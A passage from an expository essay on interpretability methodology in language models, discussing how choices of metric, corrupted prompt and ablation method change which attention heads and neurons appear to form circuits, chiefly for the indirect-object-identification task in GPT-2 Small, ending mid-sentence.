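The component raises the combined probability of the two names from 0.53 to 0.89, but it doesn't make the model any better at choosing between them. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, argue that a head which boosts every name should not count as part of the IOI circuit, and they favor the logit difference because it leaves such heads out. On Cummins's definition, they are right if the target capacity is choosing "Mary" over "John". But the component does have a function relative to the capacity to produce "Mary" rather than other possible continuations, such as "the" or "his".

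The metrics can also disagree in the other direction. If a component lowers the logit of "John" by 1 and changes no other logit, the logit difference rises from 2 to 3, but the probability of "Mary" rises only from 0.47 to 0.49, because "John" was already unlikely.

Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, because it suits how the network works. Components add vectors to the residual stream, so a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit, but how much this changes the probability depends on what the other components contribute. Adding 2 to a logit raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.88, but a probability of 0.001 to only 0.007. Accuracy is cruder still, since it reflects a component's contribution only if that contribution moves the right answer into first place.

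The logit difference has its own weakness. Suppose it is 4 on the original prompt and −4 on the corrupted one. A patch that merely scrambles the model, leaving it with no preference between the answers, brings the logit difference to 0 and so appears to restore half of the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise researchers to check each answer separately. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) does this by reporting the log-probability of both answers alongside the logit difference.

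The choice of score sometimes hardly matters. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of how steering affects whether models refuse requests, found only marginal differences between using the logit difference and using a score based on KL divergence. For IOI, however, *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) found that the choice of score caused more disagreement between analyses than any other single choice.

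### A corrupted prompt is a contrast

Many why-questions have an unstated "rather than". *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. One could explain the label by mentioning the beak, feathers and wings. But if the question is why the program chose a crow rather than a magpie, these features don't answer it, because magpies have them too. A good answer would mention the magpie's white colouring.

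Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, applied this idea to the words in a prompt. After "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Standard methods usually identify "from" as the most important word, which explains why a verb ending in "-ing" comes next but not why that verb is "barking". Yin and Neubig's method highlighted "dog" when they asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" when they asked why it predicted "barking" rather than "walking".

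Which components count also depends on the target capacity. "Why Mary rather than John?" and "Why a name rather than another word?" are questions about different capacities. To study the first, a researcher can use a corrupted prompt whose right answer is "John". To study the second, they might use "When Mary and John went to the store, John said he wanted to", where the next word should be a verb. A component that makes both names more likely could matter a lot in the second experiment and not at all in the first.

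One can see how the two choices combine in attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Let $\mathbf a(x)$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $\mathbf a(\tilde x)$ its activation on the corrupted one, and $m$ the metric. The effect of restoring the original activation is roughly

$$\big(\mathbf a(x)-\mathbf a(\tilde x)\big)\cdot\nabla_{\mathbf a}\,m,$$

where the gradient $\nabla_{\mathbf a}\,m$ says how the metric responds to small changes in the activation. A component counts only if its activation differs between the prompts and the metric is sensitive to that difference. A near-constant neuron will therefore hardly register, whichever corrupted prompt the researcher picks, even if the model relies on it.

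IOI sentences allow several contrasts, and Heimersheim and Nanda list what each of them traces. Adapted to the sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives someone a drink, their list looks like this:

| Names in the corrupted prompt | Right answer | What the contrast traces |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, John, John | Alice | Which names appear |
| Mary, John, Mary | John | Who the recipient is, and whether that name comes first or second |
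| John, Mary, Mary | John | Who the recipient is, but not the position of the name |
| Mary, John, Alice | None | Whether any name occurs twice |
| Alice, Bob, Carol | None | Everything relevant to the task |

They recommend small changes to the prompt when looking for a circuit, because these make it easier to tell what each component responds to. To confirm a circuit, researchers should use prompts that vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle.

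### Gaussian noise and token replacement

In 2023 researchers had no agreed way to corrupt a prompt or score a patch, so Zhang and Nanda studied how much the choice mattered. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. Gaussian noise adds large random numbers to the vectors that represent the key tokens, such as the name of a landmark. Token replacement swaps those tokens for similar ones, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" becomes "The Colosseum is in".

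A year earlier, Kevin Meng and colleagues had corrupted prompts with noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers, while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda tested this claim on 145 pairs of factual prompts, restoring five neighbouring MLP layers at a time. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but showed almost no peak with token replacement. The peak was two to five times higher under noise whether they restored more layers at once or fewer.

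Restoring several layers at once also made the peak look sharper. In the noise experiments scored by probability, restoring three, five or ten layers together gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the layers' separate effects. Such a peak reflects the joint effect of the whole group, so it is weak evidence that any one layer stores the fact.

The corruption method and metric together changed which tokens seemed more important. Zhang and Nanda compared the total effect at the last token of the subject with that at its middle tokens. When they replaced tokens and measured probability, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large. When they added noise and measured logit difference, it was 0.77 times as large, which made the middle tokens seem more important. Meng's claim about the last token therefore gets much more support from the first pair of choices than from the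 second.

Noise doesn't always produce sharper peaks than token replacement. When Zhang and Nanda studied addition and subtraction in a larger model, GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peaks, by a factor of up to four. For multiplication, the two methods gave nearly the same results.

They then looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small, using 500 prompts. They corrupted the second "John", either with noise or by replacing it with "Mary", and restored one attention head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With probability as the metric and token replacement as the corruption, they detected one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and one of the two negative name movers. With noise, they detected none of the name movers, two S-inhibition heads and both negative name movers. All of these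 heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found, but neither method came close to finding all of it.

Agreement between methods varied across other tasks. When the model had to complete a prompt with a later year, noise and token replacement identified mostly different heads. In a four-layer model that completes code documentation, every combination of corruption and metric identified L3H0 and L3H6, along with various others.

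### When noise breaks the mechanism

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise often misleads because it gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training. Their evidence comes from the name mover heads, which give the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average in ordinary IOI sentences. After token replacement, they attend in much the same way to the name that is now correct. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one name and 0.21 to the other.

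The damage from noise is also harder to repair. Restoring the S-inhibition heads should direct the name movers' attention, but this recovered only 0.49 of the logit difference after noise, compared with 1.04 after token replacement, where 1 means full recovery. Noise also made L0H10 look harmful, although Wang and colleagues had found that this head helps by signalling that a name occurs twice. The head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly.

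Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, and they don't claim that every result obtained with noise is an illusion. But if they are right, noise is less suitable than other contrasts for studying how the model handles normal sentences, because researchers learn little about that from a head that has stopped working normally. Cummins's account allows researchers to study how a network copes with scrambled input, but Meng and colleagues wanted to explain how it recalls facts.

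### Different words reveal different heads

Experiments can also disagree about which heads count because they corrupt the prompt differently. Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI experiment with a different corruption, keeping the second "John" and replacing the first two names with random ones. When they scored the results by logit difference, they detected all three name movers and both negative name movers, but no other heads. They no longer detected the S-inhibition heads, most of which had stood out under the earlier corruption.

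Name movers copy a name, so they matter when the two prompts contain different names. S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name, which can't make the name movers copy "Mary" if the corrupted prompt doesn't contain "Mary". Both experiments can be correct, since one traces where the model gets the name from and the other traces how it selects between two names that are both in the prompt. Neither set of heads would be a complete analysis of the task.

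The probability metric can miss negative name movers, which are heads that work against the original answer. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary", the probability of that answer fell to 0.03, so restoring one of these heads could lower it by at most 0.03, however strong the head was. Restoring L11H10 lowered it by 0.022, short of the cutoff of about 0.027. With three unrelated names in the prompt, the probability was only 0.0005, and the metric also missed L10H7, the copy-suppression head. The logit difference detected both heads because it can keep falling even when the probability is near zero.

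Zhang and Nanda recommend corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens whenever suitable replacements exist, and scoring by logit difference rather than probability. They consider KL divergence reasonable for finding circuits. They also advise trying corruptions of different tokens, and restoring several layers together only when single layers have small effects. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, always by restoring clean activations in a corrupted run.

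### Restoring a signal or destroying it

When either of two heads can supply the answer alone, denoising, which restores clean activations, finds both heads, while noising, which inserts corrupted activations, misses both. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the reverse happens when the model needs both heads. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, because the other is still corrupted.

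Their example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". When researchers corrupt the parts one at a time, the head, the neuron and the representations of both words all matter. When they restore the parts one at a time, only the neuron does. Its clean activation already reflects what the earlier parts did in the clean run, so restoring it makes those parts unnecessary. Somebody who ran only this test might conclude that the neuron completes the phrase by itself.

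Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use both noising and denoising to sort connections. Connections that only noising detects belong to an AND arrangement, where the model needs every input, while those that only denoising detects belong to an OR arrangement, where one input is enough. Connections that both tests detect add their effects. The two tests need comparable thresholds, or additive connections end up in the wrong group. Chen and colleagues found that OR arrangements typically link backup routes for the same job, while AND arrangements often join different jobs that are all necessary. Most automatic searches use only noising, so they tend to miss backups.

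Researchers can also test a pair of heads directly. Let $Y_{00}$ be the logit difference with both heads clean, $Y_{10}$ and $Y_{01}$ the values with one of them corrupted, and $Y_{11}$ the value with both corrupted. Then compute

$$T=Y_{11}-Y_{10}-Y_{01}+Y_{00}.$$

If the behaviour scores 1 when intact and 0 when absent, $T$ is 1 for an AND arrangement, −1 for an OR arrangement and 0 if the effects add. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) proposes this test because patching one head at a time generally can't show whether that head's effect would stay the same after another head changed.

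Kadu and colleagues applied it to the S-inhibition heads and name movers in GPT-2 Small. In a typical run, $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect, although the largest single value in a run was typically 17.4% of it. The heads' direct effects on the answer are therefore close to additive. But they forced the name mover's output to take set values, so they didn't test the main way S-inhibition heads are supposed to work, which is by changing where name movers attend.

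Current software doesn't always make the difference between noising and denoising clear. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers both but makes noising the default and calls denoising "the symmetric choice".

### Agreeing on the contrast

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) gave researchers a common standard for some of these choices. It is a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, with a fixed corrupted prompt for each test item and the logit difference as the metric. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted prompt largely "defines the task", and that the metric does too. For example, if the corrupted prompt replaces one name in an IOI sentence with a random name, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random one, which is not the same as producing the right name. *When Models Decide and When They Bind*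 (2026) makes the same point about multiple-choice questions and uses two kinds of corrupted prompt, one that changes the letter of the right answer and one that changes its content.

Mueller and colleagues also noticed that people used "faithfulness" for two different aims. Some wanted the components that help with a task, and others wanted every component that affects it, for better or worse. If $m(\mathcal N)$ is the full model's logit difference, $m(\mathcal C)$ the circuit's and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every component ablated, they define faithfulness as

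$$f(\mathcal C)=\frac{m(\mathcal C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\mathcal N)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

They then compute two scores from circuits $\mathcal C_k$ that keep a fraction $k$ of the model's connections:

$$\mathrm{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(\mathcal C_k)\,dk,\qquad \mathrm{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(\mathcal C_k)|\,dk.$$

A high CPR means that the circuits do the task well, and a CMD near zero means that they behave like the full model. Leaving out a head like L10H7 can make a circuit favor the right name more strongly than GPT-2 Small does, which raises CPR but worsens CMD.

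In a 2025 competition that used the benchmark, three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small was 2.43. The full model would score 1, so these circuits favored the right name far more strongly than it did. A common standard makes methods easier to compare, but it can't determine which contrast is worth explaining.

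The choice of corrupted prompt may also matter less for some tasks than for others. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) studies how protein language models, which predict amino acids instead of words, detect repeated sequences. Different ways of corrupting the sequences led to circuits that differed in size but shared a core. The smallest circuits, which came from replacing amino acids with similar ones, were largely contained in the others.

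In *Beyond Patching*, Yujie Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to find a circuit without using corrupted prompts. They paraphrase each prompt several times and calculate how the task's loss responds to changes in the model's weights. Because the paraphrases differ in wording, what they have in common should reflect the task. In GPT-2 Small, the method's ten top-ranked heads for IOI all belonged to the known circuit. But the researchers still choose the loss and decide which sentences count as paraphrases, and they use corrupted activations afterwards to test the ranking.

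## How does the way a part is removed change its function?

Two researchers who use the same prompts, metric and contrast can still disagree about which parts of a network matter, because they remove parts in different ways. Later components always take some vector as input, so ablating a part always means replacing its activation with another, and the researcher has to choose the replacement.

### What each replacement removes

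Besides zero ablation and mean ablation, which uses a component's average activation over a reference set of inputs, there is resample ablation. It writes the activation that the component takes on one other input, often a corrupted prompt, in which case it is a form of activation patching. To compare the three, split the activation on input $x$ into two parts:

$$\mathbf a(x)=\bar{\mathbf a}+\mathbf d(x).$$

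Here $\bar{\mathbf a}$ is the average over the reference set and $\mathbf d(x)$ is whatever is particular to $x$. Zero ablation removes both terms. Mean ablation removes only $\mathbf d(x)$, and resample ablation replaces it with $\mathbf d(x')$ from the other input.

Suppose that in IOI sentences a component adds 3 to the logit of every name and another 2 to the recipient's name, "Mary". Zero ablation removes both contributions. Mean ablation over IOI sentences with random names keeps the 3 but spreads the extra 2 over many names. Resampling from a sentence in which Alice is the recipient also keeps the 3, but gives the extra 2 to "Alice". Someone who measures the probability of "Mary" will find under zero ablation that the component helps the model produce a name at all, but under the other two methods only that it helps the model pick the right one. The result also depends on the reference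 set. If the average came from ordinary web text, where the next word is seldom a name, mean ablation would remove most of the 3 as well.

Resampling can add false information as well as remove true information. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested a model that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. The model was right about a third of the time, which is chance level, when they mean-ablated all of it, but it was never right when they resampled from prompts about athletes in other sports.

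Miller and colleagues consider mean and resample ablation more principled than zero ablation, which can give later components inputs unlike any that occurred in training. But mean ablation can also produce unnatural values. If a neuron's activation is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the rest, mean ablation sets it to 5, a value it never normally takes.

### Retesting the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit for picking the right name by ablating everything outside it, and the circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 Small's logit difference. Miller and colleagues describe such a test by six choices:

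| Choice | Options | Original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the units | Layers, heads, neurons or features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Components, single connections (edges) or whole paths | Components |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, mean or resampled | Mean over sentences with three unrelated names |
| Token positions | All, or only some | Only some |
| Direction | Destroy the clean signal, or restore it in a corrupted run | Destroy it |
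| Which set | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two made all the same choices. They then retested the IOI circuit in several ways. Ablating edges instead of components gave substantially higher scores. When they did this only at the positions specified by the circuit, the median score was well above 100%, which means the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the whole model does. They find this concerning because this version most directly tests Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, which is about particular connections at particular positions.

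Ablating at every position lowered the score. So did resampling instead of using the mean, although the difference was statistically clear only for ablations of components. With mean ablation, the score rose with the number of sentences averaged. It was also higher for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" than for those that begin "When Mary and John", with Mary as the recipient in both.

The score also depends on the order of two steps of arithmetic. Let $m_i$ be the full model's logit difference on prompt $i$ and $c_i$ the circuit's. Wang and colleagues averaged each over all $n$ prompts and then divided, but one could also divide first and then average:

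$$\frac{\sum_i c_i}{\sum_i m_i}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{c_i}{m_i}.$$

Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The first formula gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%. The second averages 75% and 200% to get 138%. The second formula gives a near tie as much weight as a clear preference, and it produced substantially higher scores on the IOI prompts. On a few prompts, the circuit's score was tens of thousands of per cent.

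All of this affects whether the analysis is adequate, as Cummins's definition requires, but it doesn't change what a name mover head does. The 87% is weaker evidence of adequacy than it looks, because it averages over prompts on which the circuit does much better or much worse than the model. Miller and colleagues add that Wang and colleagues might have settled on a different circuit if they had used another test.

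### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not the other

When two tests of a trained network disagree, it is hard to tell whether one of them is wrong. Miller and colleagues therefore also studied tiny transformers whose computation is known, because a compiler called Tracr generated their weights from a short, known program.

One of these models reads a string of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are x. For "y, x, z, x, w" it gives 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5 and 0.4. The model has two layers, but uses only the MLP in the first and the single attention head in the second. The MLP presumably marks which letters are x, and the head averages the marks over the letters so far. To do this, the head needs the position of each letter, which it gets through an edge directly from the input.

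If a researcher zero-ablates that edge, the head loses the positions, so the edge belongs to the circuit. Resampling the edge from another string changes nothing, because the third letter is in third position in every string, so under this method the edge doesn't belong to the circuit.

Conmy and colleagues had used this model to test three automatic search methods, including their own, ACDC. All three methods used resampling or an approximation to it, but Conmy and colleagues compared the results with the "true" circuit for zero ablation, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues adapted the two methods other than ACDC to work on edges, then compared all three with the true circuit for resampling. Each method found that circuit perfectly.

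They conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit by itself, because "the ablation partly determines the task". The edge belongs in the circuit if and only if finding the positions is part of the task. By the same reasoning, they say researchers studying IOI should use zero ablation if they want the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name, and mean ablation if they take it for granted that a name comes next.

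The conclusion holds when researchers specify a capacity only by listing prompts, but they could first say what they want to explain. If they want to explain the model's capacity to output the right proportion for any string, then the head needs the positions, and the edge has the function of supplying them whichever ablation researchers use. Resampling doesn't reveal this function because the positions never vary. If they want to explain why the model outputs 0.4 for this string rather than 0.2, as it would for a string with one fewer x, the positions are background that both cases share. Choosing between zero and resample ablation is then much like choosing a corrupted prompt, since each choice determines which contrast is explained.

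### Twelve neurons that hardly vary

Something similar happens in a trained model. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the margin, which is the logit of the right letter minus the logit of the wrong one. Yavuz chose 12 neurons from two layers for their effect under zero ablation, and intervened only at the last token of the prompt.

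Zeroing all 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons hardly changed it. Researchers might also take other results as signs of a real mechanism. Yavuz measured all 4,096 subsets of the group and found that each subset's effect was almost exactly the sum of its neurons' individual effects. The subsets that mattered most for one wording of a question also mattered most for other wordings. On ten new questions, zeroing the same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24%.

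Yavuz then replaced the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by about 1% at most, even when the other question had a different correct letter. Replacing them with their averages over other capital questions also made almost no difference. The activations had a median size of 2.53 but typically differed from those averages by only 0.12. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no evidence that the neurons carry anything specific to a question.

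The group passed the earlier checks because a constant signal can pass all of them. Comparing the group with random neurons tests whether it matters, but not whether it carries information about Paris. If the model needs the same signal on every capital question, removing that signal will do similar damage whatever the wording or the city, so passing the check on new questions doesn't show that the group carries information about a particular city. Additivity shows only that the neurons don't depend much on one another.

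The selection method also favoured neurons like these. Yavuz ranked neurons partly by an estimate of their effect under zero ablation,

$$a\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $m$ the margin. A neuron with a large constant activation can score highly. Attribution patching, which uses the difference between two activations instead of $a$, would give the same neuron a score close to zero.

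These neurons are a real counterpart of the imaginary near-constant neuron in the comparison of restrictions on Cummins's account, and they may well have a function. They help the model prefer the right letter whether it is A or B, so they can't just favour one letter. They probably help later components work, or affect the final rescaling of the logits. Yavuz doesn't trace how, so there isn't yet an analysis in which the neurons have a role. It would be a mistake to say that their function is to retrieve capitals, or to infer from the resampling test that they have no function in answering the questions.

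All the replacement values came from capital questions in the same format. Resampling from a different kind of prompt might show, for instance, that the neurons respond to multiple-choice questions. The experiment also used only 20 questions and one model of 0.6 billion parameters. In a second study, on questions that require two facts, Yavuz found that replacing the values of some groups of neurons with values from other questions did change the answer.

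### When the replacement makes little difference

The choice of replacement often matters less than this. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* reports that removing five attention heads from Llama-3.1-8B reduced performance on school maths problems by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared the two replacements across six tasks and five models. The drops in accuracy under the two had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and whole MLPs, and 0.80 or 0.86 for circuits made of neurons, depending on the method used to find the circuits.

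Li and Subramani's results don't conflict with Yavuz's. They chose components with refined versions of attribution patching, which barely detects near-constant neurons, so they mostly selected components that vary with the task. The two ablations give similar results for such components.

The replacement matters more when researchers keep a circuit and remove everything else. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, picked out the components behind individual predictions in a model built like GPT-2 Small, and tested them in both ways:

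| Test | Zero | Mean | Resample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the components: predictions that change | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| Keep only the components: predictions that survive | 33% | 5% | 3% |

Zero ablation makes the circuit look much more self-sufficient than the other two methods do. Oskin attributes this to the many components that reduce support for the predicted token. Across 18 models, their combined effect was typically seven times as large as the net support for the token. Zeroing everything outside the circuit removes this opposition, so the circuit can produce the token more easily than the intact model can. This may be part of the reason a circuit reproduces an answer under zero ablation.

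### Self-repair

Even with a sensible replacement, the effect of removing a part differs from the part's contribution, because the rest of the system responds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from zebra finches. If neuroscientists suddenly silence a certain brain region, the bird's song breaks down at once, but if they permanently destroy the region, the song recovers. Sudden silencing disrupts other regions that were working normally, which makes the silenced region look more essential to singing than it is.

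When part of a language model is removed, later components often compensate, which makes the part look less important. This is called self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated single attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts. A later attention layer often increased its support for the answer, and late MLPs that normally lower the answer's logit lowered it less.

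Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair for individual attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what it adds to the correct token's logit without going through later components. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in many models, but it was usually incomplete, varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the head's direct effect.

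The final rescaling may have produced 30% of the repair. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and the remaining logits grow. How often this happens also depends on what replaces the head's output. For one head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the divisor shrank 91% of the time under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and every time under zero ablation.

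Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated the sources of repair on IOI sentences. They removed heads that retrieve the right name and compared the direct contribution lost, $D$, with the fall in the logit difference, $H$:

$$H=D-R-B-N.$$

$R$ is the part of the repair that occurs because copy-suppression heads have less to suppress. $B$ is the net change in the contributions of all other heads and MLPs, and $N$ is the effect of the final rescaling. When Gupta and colleagues removed ten heads from GPT-2 XL, the model repaired 0.97 logits, of which 0.32 came from reduced suppression and 0.51 from other components.

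They then compared six Pythia models at the same direct loss of 0.5. The smallest, with 410 million parameters, repaired about 0.55, so it ended up favouring the right name slightly more than before. The largest, with 12 billion, repaired only about a quarter of the loss. One reason is that copy-suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release.

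The retrieval heads in the small model seem to do nothing for the task, or even to hinder it, if we judge them by the effect of removing them. But they can still have the function of retrieving the name, just as a name mover with a backup can. The comparison also gives us a reason not to assume that an ablation will have the same effect in a large model as in a small one, though Gupta and colleagues studied only IOI.

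### Do backup parts have the function of repair?

It is tempting to say that the components that compensate are there for emergencies, but they may just be doing what they always do. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue for this by changing a component gradually instead of removing it. They take two prompts with opposite answers, on which the component's activations are $a(x)$ and $a(x')$. Let $m$ be the midpoint between these values and $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$ the difference. They then set the activation to

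$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

The component has its normal value at $\lambda=1$, its value from the other prompt at $\lambda=-1$, and a value that favours neither answer at $\lambda=0$.

In GPT-2 Small, Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers in this way and measured what ten later heads contributed to the right name. The contributions of seven heads, including five backup name movers, rose roughly in a straight line as the name movers' signal weakened. If a backup head switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. The copy-suppression head L10H7 had the steepest response, seven times as steep as the next. Another head had a curved response, but this became nearly straight once they also controlled L10H7.

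Their evidence doesn't establish an exact law. They checked the lines at values of $\lambda$ between those they had used to fit them, and the lines failed outside the natural range. But even a smooth curve is evidence against the idea that these heads switch on only after damage, because it suggests that they already respond to ordinary variation in the name movers in an undamaged model. Rushing and Nanda had doubted that self-repair has a single explanation, but Ahmad and colleagues think this response provides one. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) adds some support from a vision model, in which compensation depended on what the removed block computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

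The model's ability to keep picking the right name after damage may therefore be a by-product of how the backup heads always behave. If so, their function in repair is weak evidence of their function in the intact model.

The same scale shows why zero ablation can be drastic. Setting the activation to zero corresponds to $\lambda=2m/\Delta$, which is large when a component's activation is large relative to how much it varies. Suppose one of Yavuz's neurons has activations of 2.41 and 2.65 on two questions, which is about the typical spread. Then the midpoint $m$ is 2.53, the difference $\Delta$ is 0.24 and $\lambda$ is about 21. Zeroing the neuron moves its activation about 21 times as far from the midpoint as either question does, while resampling keeps it within its normal range.

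## Do analysts who study the same behaviour find the same functional parts?

Two analysts who disagree about which parts of a network produce a behaviour may be explaining different capacities. Zhang and Nanda, for example, found different heads in their IOI experiments when they used different corrupted prompts. But analysts can also agree exactly on the capacity and still reach different analyses that pass all their tests. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, because the evidence doesn't determine which explanation is correct.

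Cummins's account allows a part's function to vary with the capacity being explained. Underdetermination is a harder problem for the account, because if two analyses of the same capacity give a neuron different functions, it is hard to see how both could describe what the network does.

Analysts can find out which problem they have by exchanging prompts, metrics and replacement values. If each then finds the other's parts, they were explaining different capacities. If they still disagree, they have to check whether their circuits work differently, because two sets of connections can carry out the same procedure. A network may also contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls overdetermination. In that case, both analysts may have found a real mechanism, and their only mistake is to assume there are no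 others.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, held the capacity fixed. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit in it by deleting everything else. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR without error.

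They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler gates, for instance

$$(a\ \text{or}\ b)\ \text{and not}\ (a\ \text{and}\ b)\qquad\text{or}\qquad(a\ \text{and not}\ b)\ \text{or}\ (b\ \text{and not}\ a).$$

A single neuron can also be read as more than one logic gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. An analyst who counts any activation above 0.5 as "on" will say that the neuron computes "or", while one who uses a cutoff of 1.5 will say that it computes "and". Méloux and colleagues accepted any reading that was consistent throughout the circuit, and the 85 circuits had an average of about 536 such readings each.

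They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from a procedure and looking for neurons that respond to interventions as the procedure's steps should. They tried only two procedures for XOR on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. They therefore couldn't determine from the causal test which procedure the network uses.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and none of the networks had exactly one. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since their parts have to serve many tasks. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 perfect circuits in the last few layers of a bigger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

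These counts probably overstate the disagreement. A circuit with one extra, idle connection presumably counts as a different circuit. The neuron with activations 0, 1 and 2 distinguishes three cases, so describing it as either "or" or "and" leaves something out. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter standard, on which an explanation must account for all of the network's states, might help. They don't think choosing the simplest circuit would help, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in their experiments.

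### Two nearly separate circuits for IOI

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can look for a second one that differs from the first. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. With everything else in the model set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher score than the wrong one in every test sentence. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, about twice as many as two random selections of those sizes would share.

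This test is loose, because a circuit passes if "Mary" is more probable than "John", whatever probabilities it gives other words. Chen and colleagues tried another search method with two goals. When circuits only had to get the name right, the least similar pair shared 6.4% of their combined connections. When circuits had to match the full model's predictions for the whole vocabulary, the least similar pair shared 34%. So specifying the capacity more fully removes some of the apparent underdetermination, although 34% is still far from agreement.

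They also removed connections from the set that their circuits had in common until only three were left. This circuit still picked the right name 86.7% of the time. Its connections run from the input to the first MLP, then to L10H7, then to the output. L10H7 is the copy-suppression head, which lowers the right name's score in the intact model. In the small circuit, the connections supply what the head writes but nothing to direct its attention, so it presumably attends about equally to every word. "John" occurs twice, so the head lowers the score of "John" more than that of "Mary", the right name. If that is right, the circuit gets the answer in a way that the full model doesn't rely on, and reproducing a model's answers is poor evidence that an analysis describes the model's own procedure.

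When Chen and colleagues excluded the three connections, their search found no circuit that did IOI with more than 80% accuracy. But it did find accurate circuits without those connections once they split the task by which name comes first. Whether the connections are essential therefore depends on whether IOI counts as one capacity or two, which is a question about what to explain.

### Would two auditors file the same report?

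The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation that includes "the general logic of the AI system". It also gives some people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation. Mahale asked whether circuits could supply this information reliably, and in particular whether two competent analysts would file compatible statements if they studied the same model with the same software but chose different reasonable settings.

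Mahale used GPT-2 Small and the IOI task, and took every setting from a published implementation. The settings were the search objective, the ablation method, the corrupted prompts, the metric, the threshold for a circuit's size, the version of the prompts and the sample of prompts. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about which layers dominate and how widely the behaviour is spread.

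If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits lead to statement $c$, the probability that two circuits chosen at random lead to different statements is

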